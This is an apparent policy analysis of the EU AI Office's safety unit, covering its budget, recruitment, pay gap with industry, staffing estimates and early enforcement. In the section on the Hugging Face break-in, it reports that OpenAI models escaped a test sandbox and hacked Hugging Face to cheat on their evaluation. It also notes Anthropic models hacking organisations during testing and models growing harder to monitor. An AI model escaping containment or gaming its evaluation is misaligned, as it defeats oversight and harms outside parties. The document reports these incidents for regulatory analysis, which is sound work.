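| External staff and related expenses | 2.642 | 6.283 | 7.283 |
| Officials and related expenses | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Other spending from the programme's AI funds | 0.500 | 0.500 | None |
| Total | 4.107 | 7.748 | 8.248 |

These totals overstate the new spending because they include the salaries of the 15 people who already worked for the office. The 2027 estimate includes €4.858 million to pay the 48 external staff, or about €101,000 each, so the 38 new posts would cost roughly €3.8 million a year. The five permanent officials cost €188,000 each, and this higher cost may be one reason the Commission chose to recruit contract agents.

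The only published budget figure for the whole office is €46.5 million. Transformer attributes it to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and compares it with the British institute's initial £100 million. Transformer does not specify which years the €46.5 million covers or whether it includes salaries, computing and outside studies.

The Digital Omnibus gives staff costs of €101,000 to €188,000 per person. At those rates, an office of 140 would spend roughly €14 million to €26 million a year on pay, so €46.5 million would cover about two to three years of salaries at the office's present size. The sum could be a budget for several years, or a single year's budget with a lot of money for computing and research contracts. The details have not been published, so it isn't safe to assume that the figure is annual. The comparison with the British institute is equally uncertain, because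 the two sums may cover different periods and expenses.

### The 2027 budget and the next long-term budget

The new posts depend on negotiations over the 2027 budget and the long-term budget for 2028–2034. The Commission intended to use the 2027 budget to move €6.283 million within the Digital Europe Programme to pay for the external staff, but in July 2026 it was still treating that money as uncertain. The call for applications allows it to postpone, reduce or stop the recruitment depending on the outcome of both negotiations.

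The long-term budget that starts in 2028 matters for people hired in 2027 because their first contracts last one year. Someone who starts in September 2027 will need a renewal in September 2028, under the new budget. The Commission can extend these contracts to a maximum of six years, so most of that person's possible time at the office falls in the new budget period.

The Commission's July 2025 proposal for that period would merge the Digital Europe Programme into a larger European Competitiveness Fund. The office would then need a new source of funding for its contract staff. If the €8.248 million in the last column of the financial statement is a yearly cost, as it appears to be, the duties added by the Digital Omnibus would require almost €58 million over the seven years. That is a tiny part of the EU budget, but the office would have to compete for it with the AI projects the same fund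 is supposed to support.

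## Hiring for the EU unit that oversees AI models

The AI safety unit competes for recruits with the companies building the most capable models. It had about 40 staff by the summer of 2026 and is due to get some of the contract jobs planned for 2027. The unit had no permanent head for its first 18 months, and the office took more than two years to find a lead scientific adviser.

### How many people work in the unit

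According to Transformer, the unit's first employee was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the think tank RAND. In 2024, the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the whole AI Office in two hiring rounds. That December, Voss counted about 30 people working on the AI Act across the office, so the safety unit probably had well under 30 people then, though it has since grown beyond Voss's figure.

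In June 2026, Virkkunen told the European Parliament in a written reply that the unit had over 40 staff. Stan put the number at 36 in a headline on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI confirmed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Politico appears to have published that number a day earlier, and it doesn't seem to come from an official Commission document. On 27 September, the New York Times put the number at about 40, in an article that Uuk summarised.

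Staff turnover alone probably doesn't explain the differences. A fall from over 40 to 36 would mean that at least five people left within weeks. The unit would then have had to replace most of them by late September, and the Commission rarely hires that fast. However, the newspaper may have rounded 36 up to 40, so a real fall remains possible.

The two counts most likely differ in whom they include. Five trainees or experts on loan from national governments would account for the difference between 36 and 41. Vacancies are an unlikely explanation because Virkkunen's higher figure described the people the office employs, not funded posts. "About 40" is therefore a fair figure for the unit, with 36 as the low estimate.

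Pisonero Hernández reported that Virkkunen told Parliament most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Virkkunen gave no exact share. She was answering Piotr Müller, a Polish member who had asked, after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She added that the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos, also supports the Commission's digital department.

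The EU unit that oversees AI models has to assess other risks besides hacking, and knowing how to break into a computer network doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon. In its July 2026 call for contract staff, the European Commission asked for specialists in chemical and biological threats, loss of control and harmful manipulation, as well as cybersecurity.

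### How the Commission hires

People can join the unit as permanent officials, fixed-term contract agents or seconded national experts. The table shows the usual terms under the EU's staff rules.

| | Official | Contract agent | Seconded national expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | EU-wide competition, then interviews with departments | Database, multiple-choice test and interview | Proposal by the home country, then selection by the department |
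| Time needed | Often a year or more | Several months | Varies |
| Nationality | EU citizens | EU citizens | Normally EU citizens |
| Length | Permanent after probation | One year at first, six years at most | Usually up to four years |
| Pay | Administrator grades AD 5 to AD 16 | Grades 13 to 18 for specialists and lawyers, 8 to 12 for paralegals | Home employer's salary plus a Commission allowance |

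The contract route matters most at present because all of the roughly 40 jobs planned for 2027 use it. Under the July 2026 call, a candidate goes through the following steps:

1. The candidate registers in the database of the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which handles recruitment for the EU institutions, and fills in a separate form for the AI Office.
2. On the form, the candidate chooses one of four profiles: technology specialist, legal officer, operations specialist or paralegal.
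3. When a job becomes vacant, the AI Office searches the forms for the best matches.
4. It may invite those candidates to an interview, to EPSO's computer-based test, or to both.
5. A successful candidate may receive an offer, subject to rules on conflicts of interest. Passing the test guarantees nothing.

Candidates only have to be registered with EPSO when they apply and can take the test later, which spares people with little chance of a job from sitting it. But a successful candidate would wait between four and almost sixteen months after the September deadline to start, depending on when in 2027 the job became available. Part of that wait is due to the unsettled EU budget rather than the selection procedure.

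The call describes ten kinds of technology specialist, from experts who test models for weaknesses to people who understand the chips used in training. Lawyers need at least two or three years of experience, depending on their degree, but there is no minimum for technology specialists. That makes sense in a field where a good researcher may have finished a doctorate only last year. The call doesn't divide the 40 jobs among the four profiles, so it is unclear how many of the new staff will be able to test a model.

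The six-year limit on a contract agent's total service is a bigger drawback. If it applies to the specialists recruited in 2024, they will start to leave by 2030, when few others in Europe will know as much about supervising AI companies.

Contract agents at the AI Office would have to win a competition and become officials to stay permanently. The European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026), a vacancy notice for the AI Office, mentions possible permanent contracts for contract staff in "offices, agencies, delegations or representations", but the AI Office is not one of these bodies.

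### Commission pay beside company pay

In 2025, Transformer found that recent job advertisements for the AI Office offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year. The Commission budgets about €101,000 for each external employee working on the office's new duties, which is close to $120,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used. Such budgets usually cover more than salary, so a typical contract agent probably earns less than the top of the range.

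Technical workers at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, according to Transformer. That figure is for total pay, which often includes shares at such companies, and isn't specific to one job. Petropoulos and Reddel estimated in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that a suitable scientific adviser for the office could earn six or seven figures at a company.

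A hypothetical specialist who tests models for dangerous abilities earns $120,000 at the Commission and pays an assumed 20% in tax, since EU staff pay little tax. At a company, the same person might earn $1 million, or perhaps $300,000 in a less senior job, and pay 40% in tax.

| | Commission | Company, less senior job | Company, top package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay before tax | $120,000 | $300,000 | $1 million |
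| Assumed tax rate | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Pay after tax | $96,000 | $180,000 | $600,000 |
| Compared with the Commission | | 1.9 times | 6.3 times |

In this example, the tax advantage reduces the pay gap but doesn't close it. Interesting work and legal powers over the whole industry might persuade someone in the less senior job to accept half the pay. A specialist on the top package would have to give up about half a million dollars a year. Some people would do that, but an employer can't count on finding many.

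Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the office's salaries would be considered good in most sectors but don't compete with what AI experts earn. The salaries are more competitive with university pay, so the Commission has a better chance of attracting academics than company engineers. András Baneth, a consultant who studies EU staffing, said that rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to offer more.

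### What was wrong in 2025 and what has changed

In autumn 2025, Transformer described problems besides pay. The office still had no head of the safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce risks from advanced AI, and it is a donor to Transformer's publisher.

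Requiring EU citizenship also reduces the number of candidates. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said there are very few European AI experts. Many of them go to the United States for higher pay or live in cities with a larger AI industry than Brussels, such as London and Paris.

Transformer also reported pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, which slows hiring further. Baneth doubted that a formal rule required this and thought it was more likely an unspoken political wish. But the Commission does keep a list of underrepresented member states, which its 2026 vacancy notice for a legal officer mentions, so nationality is at least a written consideration in some selections, though the list does not amount to a quota.

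At least two members of the AI Office moved to the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, according to public LinkedIn posts. They were a small share of an office of more than 125 people, but losing them would have been noticeable if both had worked in the safety unit. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved in the other direction, from the British institute to the AI safety unit, and Simon Möller joined the unit from Google. The unit was therefore attracting strong researchers even without a permanent head.

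Matthieu Delescluse became head of the AI Office's safety unit in December 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the post had been vacant since the office was set up in June 2024, and that Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy. This experience is useful for running a unit that has to turn test results into legal decisions, but it made the search for a scientist to advise the office more important. Bertuzzi also reported that a recent departure would lead to further leadership changes.

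The European Commission has responded to doubts about its capacity, but not to those about pay. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page for companies and the public, it said that the AI Office had "established the structures and competencies" it needed to use its powers from August 2026. It also said that the office had been holding technical discussions with developers for a year about how they assess and reduce risks. The office prefers to settle questions this way and use formal measures only if discussion fails.

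This approach suits a small unit, since a discussion takes less staff time than a formal investigation. But the developer's engineers know their model far better than the officials do, so the unit needs people who notice when an answer is incomplete. A general statement about competencies gives little idea of how many such people the unit has.

The Commission has also tried to improve the recruitment process. Its new database lets it search for candidates when a job becomes vacant, without advertising each vacancy. The assistant it sought in July 2026 might also help speed up hiring. These steps could shorten the wait that Uuk criticised, but they don't change the pay scales, the citizenship requirement or the six-year limit.

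### The search for a lead scientific adviser

The lead scientific adviser is supposed to guide the office's scientific work on general-purpose models, especially how it tests them. By 17 June 2024, less than three weeks after the office opened, the Commission had filled every senior post except the adviser and the head of the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Lucilla Sioli, who had led the Commission's work on AI and digital industry, became head of the office. Kilian Gross, who had developed AI policy in the same department, took over the regulatory unit.

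The Commission first looked for a lead scientific adviser on AI among its own staff, MLex reported in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Critics thought it was very unlikely to find a leading AI scientist that way, though an internal candidate would have known the institution and could have started quickly.

In 2024, when the office was a little over 100 days old, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations argued that the adviser would influence whom the office hired and how it worked. Without a respected scientist in the post, they argued, other scientists would be less willing to join, and the office would lack the people to decide whether a model poses a systemic risk, one of its hardest tasks.

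They contrasted the AI Office with its British and American counterparts. Within three months of its founding, the British institute had hired people with a combined 50 years of technical experience at leading AI companies. The American institute had appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety about as quickly. Ten people with five years' experience each would be enough to reach the British total, so it is less impressive than it sounds. Still, both institutes had filled important technical posts while the AI Office was looking for candidates inside the Commission.

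Petropoulos and Reddel suggested that if the Commission's rules really prevented it from hiring outside scientists, the AI Office might have to concentrate on regulation and leave the promotion of AI to a new European research institution. That would not have solved the problem they had described, because the Office would still have needed scientists to assess systemic risks, which is part of regulation.

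The Commission eventually opened the post to outsiders, with a deadline in December 2024. It wanted someone to ensure "an advanced level of scientific understanding" of general-purpose AI and work closely with the safety unit on testing. The post was still unfilled the following May, although dozens of people had applied, according to Euronews (2025), so a shortage of applicants was not the main problem. The Commission may have found too few of them suitable, lost some during the procedure or taken a long time to decide.

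The European Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, at the end of July 2026, about 19 months after the deadline. The AI Office had been open for 26 months, and its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect within days.

Abate is professor of verification and control, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Verification means checking, ideally by mathematical proof, that a system stays within set limits. He studies systems that involve chance. A researcher in this field might, for instance, try to prove that a delivery drone in gusty wind will stay clear of buildings in at least 99.9% of flights. Such proofs are much harder for a large language model, partly because nobody can list every situation in which it will be used. But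 the habit of defining exactly what "safe" means before testing for it should be useful to the unit.

Abate's appointment gave the critics most of what they wanted. He came from outside the Commission and has a strong scientific record, including a doctorate from Berkeley and research at Stanford. The Commission's summary of his career lists no job at a leading AI company, the kind of experience that Petropoulos and Reddel praised in the British and American appointments. Not having worked at one may be an advantage for a regulator, because he will not be helping to assess a former employer.

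The European Commission lists Abate under Italy among the members of the AI Act's scientific panel, so he could work in Britain and still meet the citizenship rule for a job in Brussels. The 60-member panel also gives the office access to people it might not be able to employ, such as Sahar Abdelnabi, who is listed under Egypt. But panel members have other jobs and can't replace full-time staff.

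### How the British institute recruits

The UK AI Security Institute competes for many of the same people and can recruit them more easily. Transformer reported that the institute pays more than typical civil service jobs and can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical posts. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that it could operate like a start-up within government because its founders had kept it free of much of the usual bureaucracy. By August 2025 it had around 250 staff, including Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind.

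The institute can also recruit more easily in one respect, because it has no law to enforce and its researchers can concentrate on advanced models. The AI Office's technology specialists also investigate possible infringements alongside lawyers and work with national authorities. Some researchers will find that less attractive than pure research, though others may prefer a job where their findings can lead to a fine.

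Some of the Commission's restrictions are easier to defend for a regulator. An EU investigator who still owns shares in an AI company could give that company grounds to challenge a decision, while a British researcher with the same shares could create only an awkward situation. Conflict-of-interest rules may therefore exclude some of the people with the most recent industry experience, or at least require them to sell their shares or stay away from certain cases.

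The same argument doesn't justify slow hiring, and it only partly justifies the citizenship requirement. A regulator that handles companies' secrets has reason to be careful about whom it employs, but a Canadian or British engineer is not obviously a greater risk than an Italian one. The July 2026 call for applications offers no exceptions for people who are not EU citizens. The EU's staff rules allow the Commission to make them, so it could widen its choice of candidates without a change in the law. Matching British pay would be harder, because the EU's legislators set the salary scales for all of its institutions.

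## Whether the EU unit is large enough for its work

The AI safety unit has about 40 people, which is probably enough to supervise the most capable models selectively but too few to check every new one itself. This judgement is based on a rough estimate of the unit's workload and on its first four months with enforcement powers.

### The work that began in August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says that only the office has this authority, so the unit can't pass cases to national regulators when it is busy.

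Companies whose models pose systemic risk have to assess those risks, reduce them and document what they did, and much of the unit's work is reading that documentation. Most leading Western developers, though not Meta, have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). Companies that haven't signed can expect more questions, so each takes more of the unit's time.

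If the documents leave doubts, the office has three powers, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes in order of severity:

1. Under Article 91 of the act, it can request documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, with the help of independent experts if it wishes, and demand access to the model and its source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

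The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if a company withholds requested information or refuses access for an evaluation. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A company facing a fine of that size will spend heavily on lawyers, so the unit's technical evidence has to be good enough for a court.

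Other work cannot be scheduled. The unit has to follow up on incidents, and the office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build products on other companies' models.

### How many people the work needs

The news site Forkast reported that the office had written to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models. Only some of them have models with systemic risk, the safety unit's main concern. The estimate below assumes 10 such companies with three new models a year each, or 15 companies with four each. It also assumes that:

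- reading one model's safety documents takes two people four weeks
- discussions with one company, including information requests, take 12 weeks of one person's time a year
- evaluating one model takes five people six weeks
- following up one incident takes two people four weeks
- a formal case that could end in a fine takes five people 42 weeks

Each employee works 42 weeks a year in this estimate and spends a quarter of that time on management, meetings and writing guidance, which leaves 31.5 weeks for supervision. The table gives the work in person-weeks (one person working for one week).

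| Task | Selective supervision | Thorough supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Reading safety documents | 30 models: 240 | 60 models: 480 |
| Discussions and information requests | 10 companies: 120 | 15 companies: 180 |
| Evaluating models | 10 models: 300 | 60 models: 1,800 |
| Following up incidents | 15 incidents: 120 | 30 incidents: 240 |
| Formal cases | 2 cases: 420 | 4 cases: 840 |
| Total person-weeks | 1,200 | 3,540 |
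| Staff needed | 38 | 112 |

On these assumptions, the present unit could read every company's documents, evaluate one model in three and run two formal cases at a time. Evaluating every model in a larger market would take almost three times as many people. Evaluation accounts for most of the difference and is also the hardest task to estimate. If each evaluation took twice as long, the unit would need about 48 people even if it still evaluated only one model in three.

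The estimate may overstate the work on formal cases, because lawyers in the AI Regulation and Compliance unit can do part of it. But it leaves out models released before August 2025, which will add a little work later. These models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) by the US law firm Wilson Sonsini, though developers will have retired many of them by then.

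A yearly average also doesn't show busy periods. On 31 July 2026, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). If each company's incidents had required ten people for a month, half the unit would have had no time for other work.

### The first four months

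The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that their title, "Simple request for information", was misleading. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler called the office's approach before August very cooperative and took the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to have prepared.

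Forkast dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's date is more reliable because his firm handles such requests for its clients. Forkast's count of more than 30 recipients is also uncertain. Forkast reports that some questions concerned safety and security and others copyright and transparency, so not all the replies will go to the safety unit.

Christoph had recommended in May that the office question every company that had signed the code, so that it would establish a routine and find gaps early. The August requests came close to this, but they also created a lot of reading. If each of 30 replies took two people two weeks, the work would take 120 person-weeks, or nearly four people's supervision time for a year.

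The office had not pursued any company for misconduct by 28 August, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

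These questions are sensible and show that someone was following up, but the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been almost four months after the first disclosures. That month, the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The Commission had evidently not yet gone beyond information requests, at least in public, and they wanted it to follow these with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market.

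The pace may be due to a shortage of staff or to caution. Information requests normally come before an evaluation, and a regulator that skipped them could lose in court. The Commission has also worried about the political consequences of acting against American companies, and a larger unit would not remove that obstacle. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US government might treat enforcement as an attack on its commercial interests.

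### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment by using a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reported that they did this to cheat on their evaluation, whose hidden answers were stored there. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that Brussels had learned of the incident "from a corporate blog".

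Critics cited the incident as evidence that the unit was too small. Staffing was part of the problem, but in July the office's lack of enforcement powers was probably a larger part. Companies' obligations had applied since August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so having 400 officials instead of 40 would not have given it any more power to demand OpenAI's records in July.

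The law's scope is a more lasting limit. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the break-in, according to a New York Times article that Uuk summarised in October. If the exemption applies, OpenAI may not have had to report the incident. However, one of the two models was Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, and developers were already comparing it with rival models that month, so it was probably on sale. That makes the exemption harder to apply. The Commission could argue for a narrow reading, but only legislators can remove the exemption.

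Staff numbers matter more for what the office does next. It can now ask OpenAI how it has changed its test environments, and it can evaluate a model on sale for the same behaviour, whatever the legal status of the July test. Judging OpenAI's answers requires people who understand how such environments fail, and a unit with few of them might have to accept the company's account.

The same distinction applies to model access. The office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos and some other advanced models, according to The Next Web. Until August, the office could only request access. A company that refuses now risks a fine, so the law has removed much of this obstacle without any new staff.

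Martino Lena (2026) mentions in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Such teams might hear of an escape before the public does. But placing three people at each of ten companies would take up 30 of the unit's 40 staff.

Martino Lena sees a further problem that neither access nor hiring would solve. Companies largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as choices. Two companies could both report that a model passed, even if one stopped testing after a week and the other after three months. Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without telling companies how to decide. It would also save the unit time by making companies' documents easier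 to compare.

### The calls for 160 and 200 staff

On 18 May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's "resourcing trajectory" didn't match the scale and complexity of its tasks. The signatories included Benifei and Axel Voss.

Voss has called for 200 staff in the whole office, which had more than 140 in June 2026. The office may have about 180 by the end of 2027, but the 38 additional posts are for duties that the Digital Omnibus added after Voss made his demand. For its original duties, the office would still be roughly 60 people short of that number.

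Voss's more recent criticism, made to Politico and summarised by Uuk in October, is broader. He said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast changes. Extra staff would do little to change those methods.

According to Christoph, Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and set the higher target for the safety work itself, recommending at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In September, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, reported that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had later called for the same number in an open letter. Neither Christoph nor AI Founders explains how the figure was calculated.

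The workload estimate provides an independent check on the figure of 160. Thorough supervision would need 112 people if each evaluation took 30 person-weeks, and 160 if each took 55, for example 11 people for five weeks. Fifty-five person-weeks is plausible for a model that has to be tested for biological weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, each by its own specialists. A staff of 160 is therefore reasonable if the EU wants to test every new model with systemic risk itself, but it is more than the unit needs if companies and outside evaluators do most of the testing and the unit checks a sample.

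How big an increase 160 would be depends on whom Pour Demain counts as supervising models.

| People counted | Number | Increase needed to reach 160 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety unit | About 40 | 120 |
| Both enforcement units in August 2026 | 71 | 89 |
| Both enforcement units plus the 38 planned posts | 109 | 51 |

The last row is the most favorable to the Commission because it includes staff hired to supervise chatbots and other products, who won't spend all their time on models.

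If only the safety unit counts, it would have to grow by about 30 people a year until 2030. That would be difficult, because the whole office grew by only slightly more than that per year between December 2024 and mid-2026. Money would be less of a problem, since 120 more people would cost about €12 million a year at the €101,000 that the Commission budgets for each external employee.

AI Founders predicts that enforcement will be selective and driven by complaints for now, but that systematic enforcement would become realistic with even half of the 160 people. This fits the estimate fairly well, since 80 people could do everything in the selective column, evaluate all 30 models instead of 10, and still have time for more incidents and formal cases.

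### The British institute as a yardstick

The UK AI Security Institute is the obvious comparison because it evaluates many of the same models. It had around 250 staff in August 2025, more than six times as many as the EU unit has now and three and a half times as many as the two enforcement units have together. Transformer also compares budgets, £100 million for the institute at its start and €46.5 million for the whole AI Office, but these figures are too loosely defined to add much to the comparison.

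The British institute is a research body, and some of its work has no equivalent in the EU unit, such as running the Alignment Project and studying how to make future systems safer. The gap in testing capacity is therefore probably smaller than the gap in headcount. It is probably still large, because even if only a third of the institute's 250 people evaluated models, that would be about 83, or twice the staff of the EU unit.

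The AI Office's legal powers increase its staffing needs in some ways and reduce them in others. A regulator needs lawyers and case managers that a research institute can do without. But the AI Act also makes companies assess their own models, and the AI Office can demand the results. Checking a company's test usually takes less time than designing and running a new one, provided the company has described it honestly.

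The EU could also use the British institute's findings. If the institute discovered that a model helped users plan a cyberattack, the AI Office could investigate that risk first. The office would still need its own evidence to impose a fine, because a company could challenge a test that the office had neither designed nor repeated.

### What the Commission can get from outside

The European Commission responds to doubts about capacity mainly by pointing to its technical discussions with companies, which it said before August it might intensify. But these discussions depend on what companies disclose, and the signatories of November's open letter objected that the most demanding obligations already rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about, for example, computing use and evaluation results.

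Contractors can help with that. Bertuzzi reports that the Commission is relying on a pool of specialised AI safety firms. The Commission has also invited bids for technical assistance that includes evaluating AI agents. If contractors did two thirds of the evaluation work in the thorough column, the unit would need about 74 people instead of 112.

That saving may be overestimated. Christoph points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, so the Commission and the companies will often want the same ones. A firm that also tests models for OpenAI may be reluctant to criticise OpenAI to a regulator. Staff in Brussels therefore have to choose contractors, define the tests and check the results. They also have to decide whether the findings amount to a breach, which they can't delegate to a contractor.

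The office can also appoint members of its 60-member scientific panel to help with evaluations. If each gave two days a month, together they would do the work of about seven full-time employees. But experts who are available only on certain days can't replace officials who can start work the day after an incident.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, which also supports the Commission, can help to judge hacking abilities but has no obvious expertise in manipulation or biology.

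Colleagues who enforce the Digital Services Act could take on some of the unit's work on ChatGPT, since both that law and the AI Act apply to it. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface, whose analysis Uuk summarised in October, considers the Digital Services Act the main framework for ChatGPT's effects on elections, minors and fundamental rights. The AI Act is still needed to regulate how developers build and train models, which the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Böswald recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments. Voss similarly told Bertuzzi that an office lacking capacity should follow the priorities of its colleagues in platform regulation and not waste energy on "niche concerns".

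Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not spend its enforcement resources only on hacking and loss of control, and should also examine risks to fundamental rights and society. But incidents like the one at Hugging Face involve both hacking and loss of control, and the response to them is hard to postpone. A smaller staff will make the unit's priorities depend more on the latest emergency.

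### What the Digital Services Act suggests about timing

The Commission's experience with the Digital Services Act is a reason not to judge the unit by the absence of fines. The act's duties for very large platforms took effect in August 2023. Within months, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. According to Christoph, none of these led to a fine in the first year, but platforms began to take the rules more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

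Enforcement then became more frequent. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) counted 19 actions under the act between May and autumn 2025, mostly to protect minors online. The AI Office started quickly by comparison, sending information requests within three weeks.

The precedent is less encouraging about the work that follows the first requests. Christoph notes that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act was larger and could draw on years of experience with competition cases. Its subject was also easier in one way, because outside researchers can observe much of what happens on a social network, while a dangerous ability in a model may go unnoticed until someone tests for it.

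Even with those advantages, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and took until December 2025 to fine it €120 million. At that pace, a case the AI Office opened in January 2027 would finish in January 2029. By then the company would probably have replaced the model under investigation several times.
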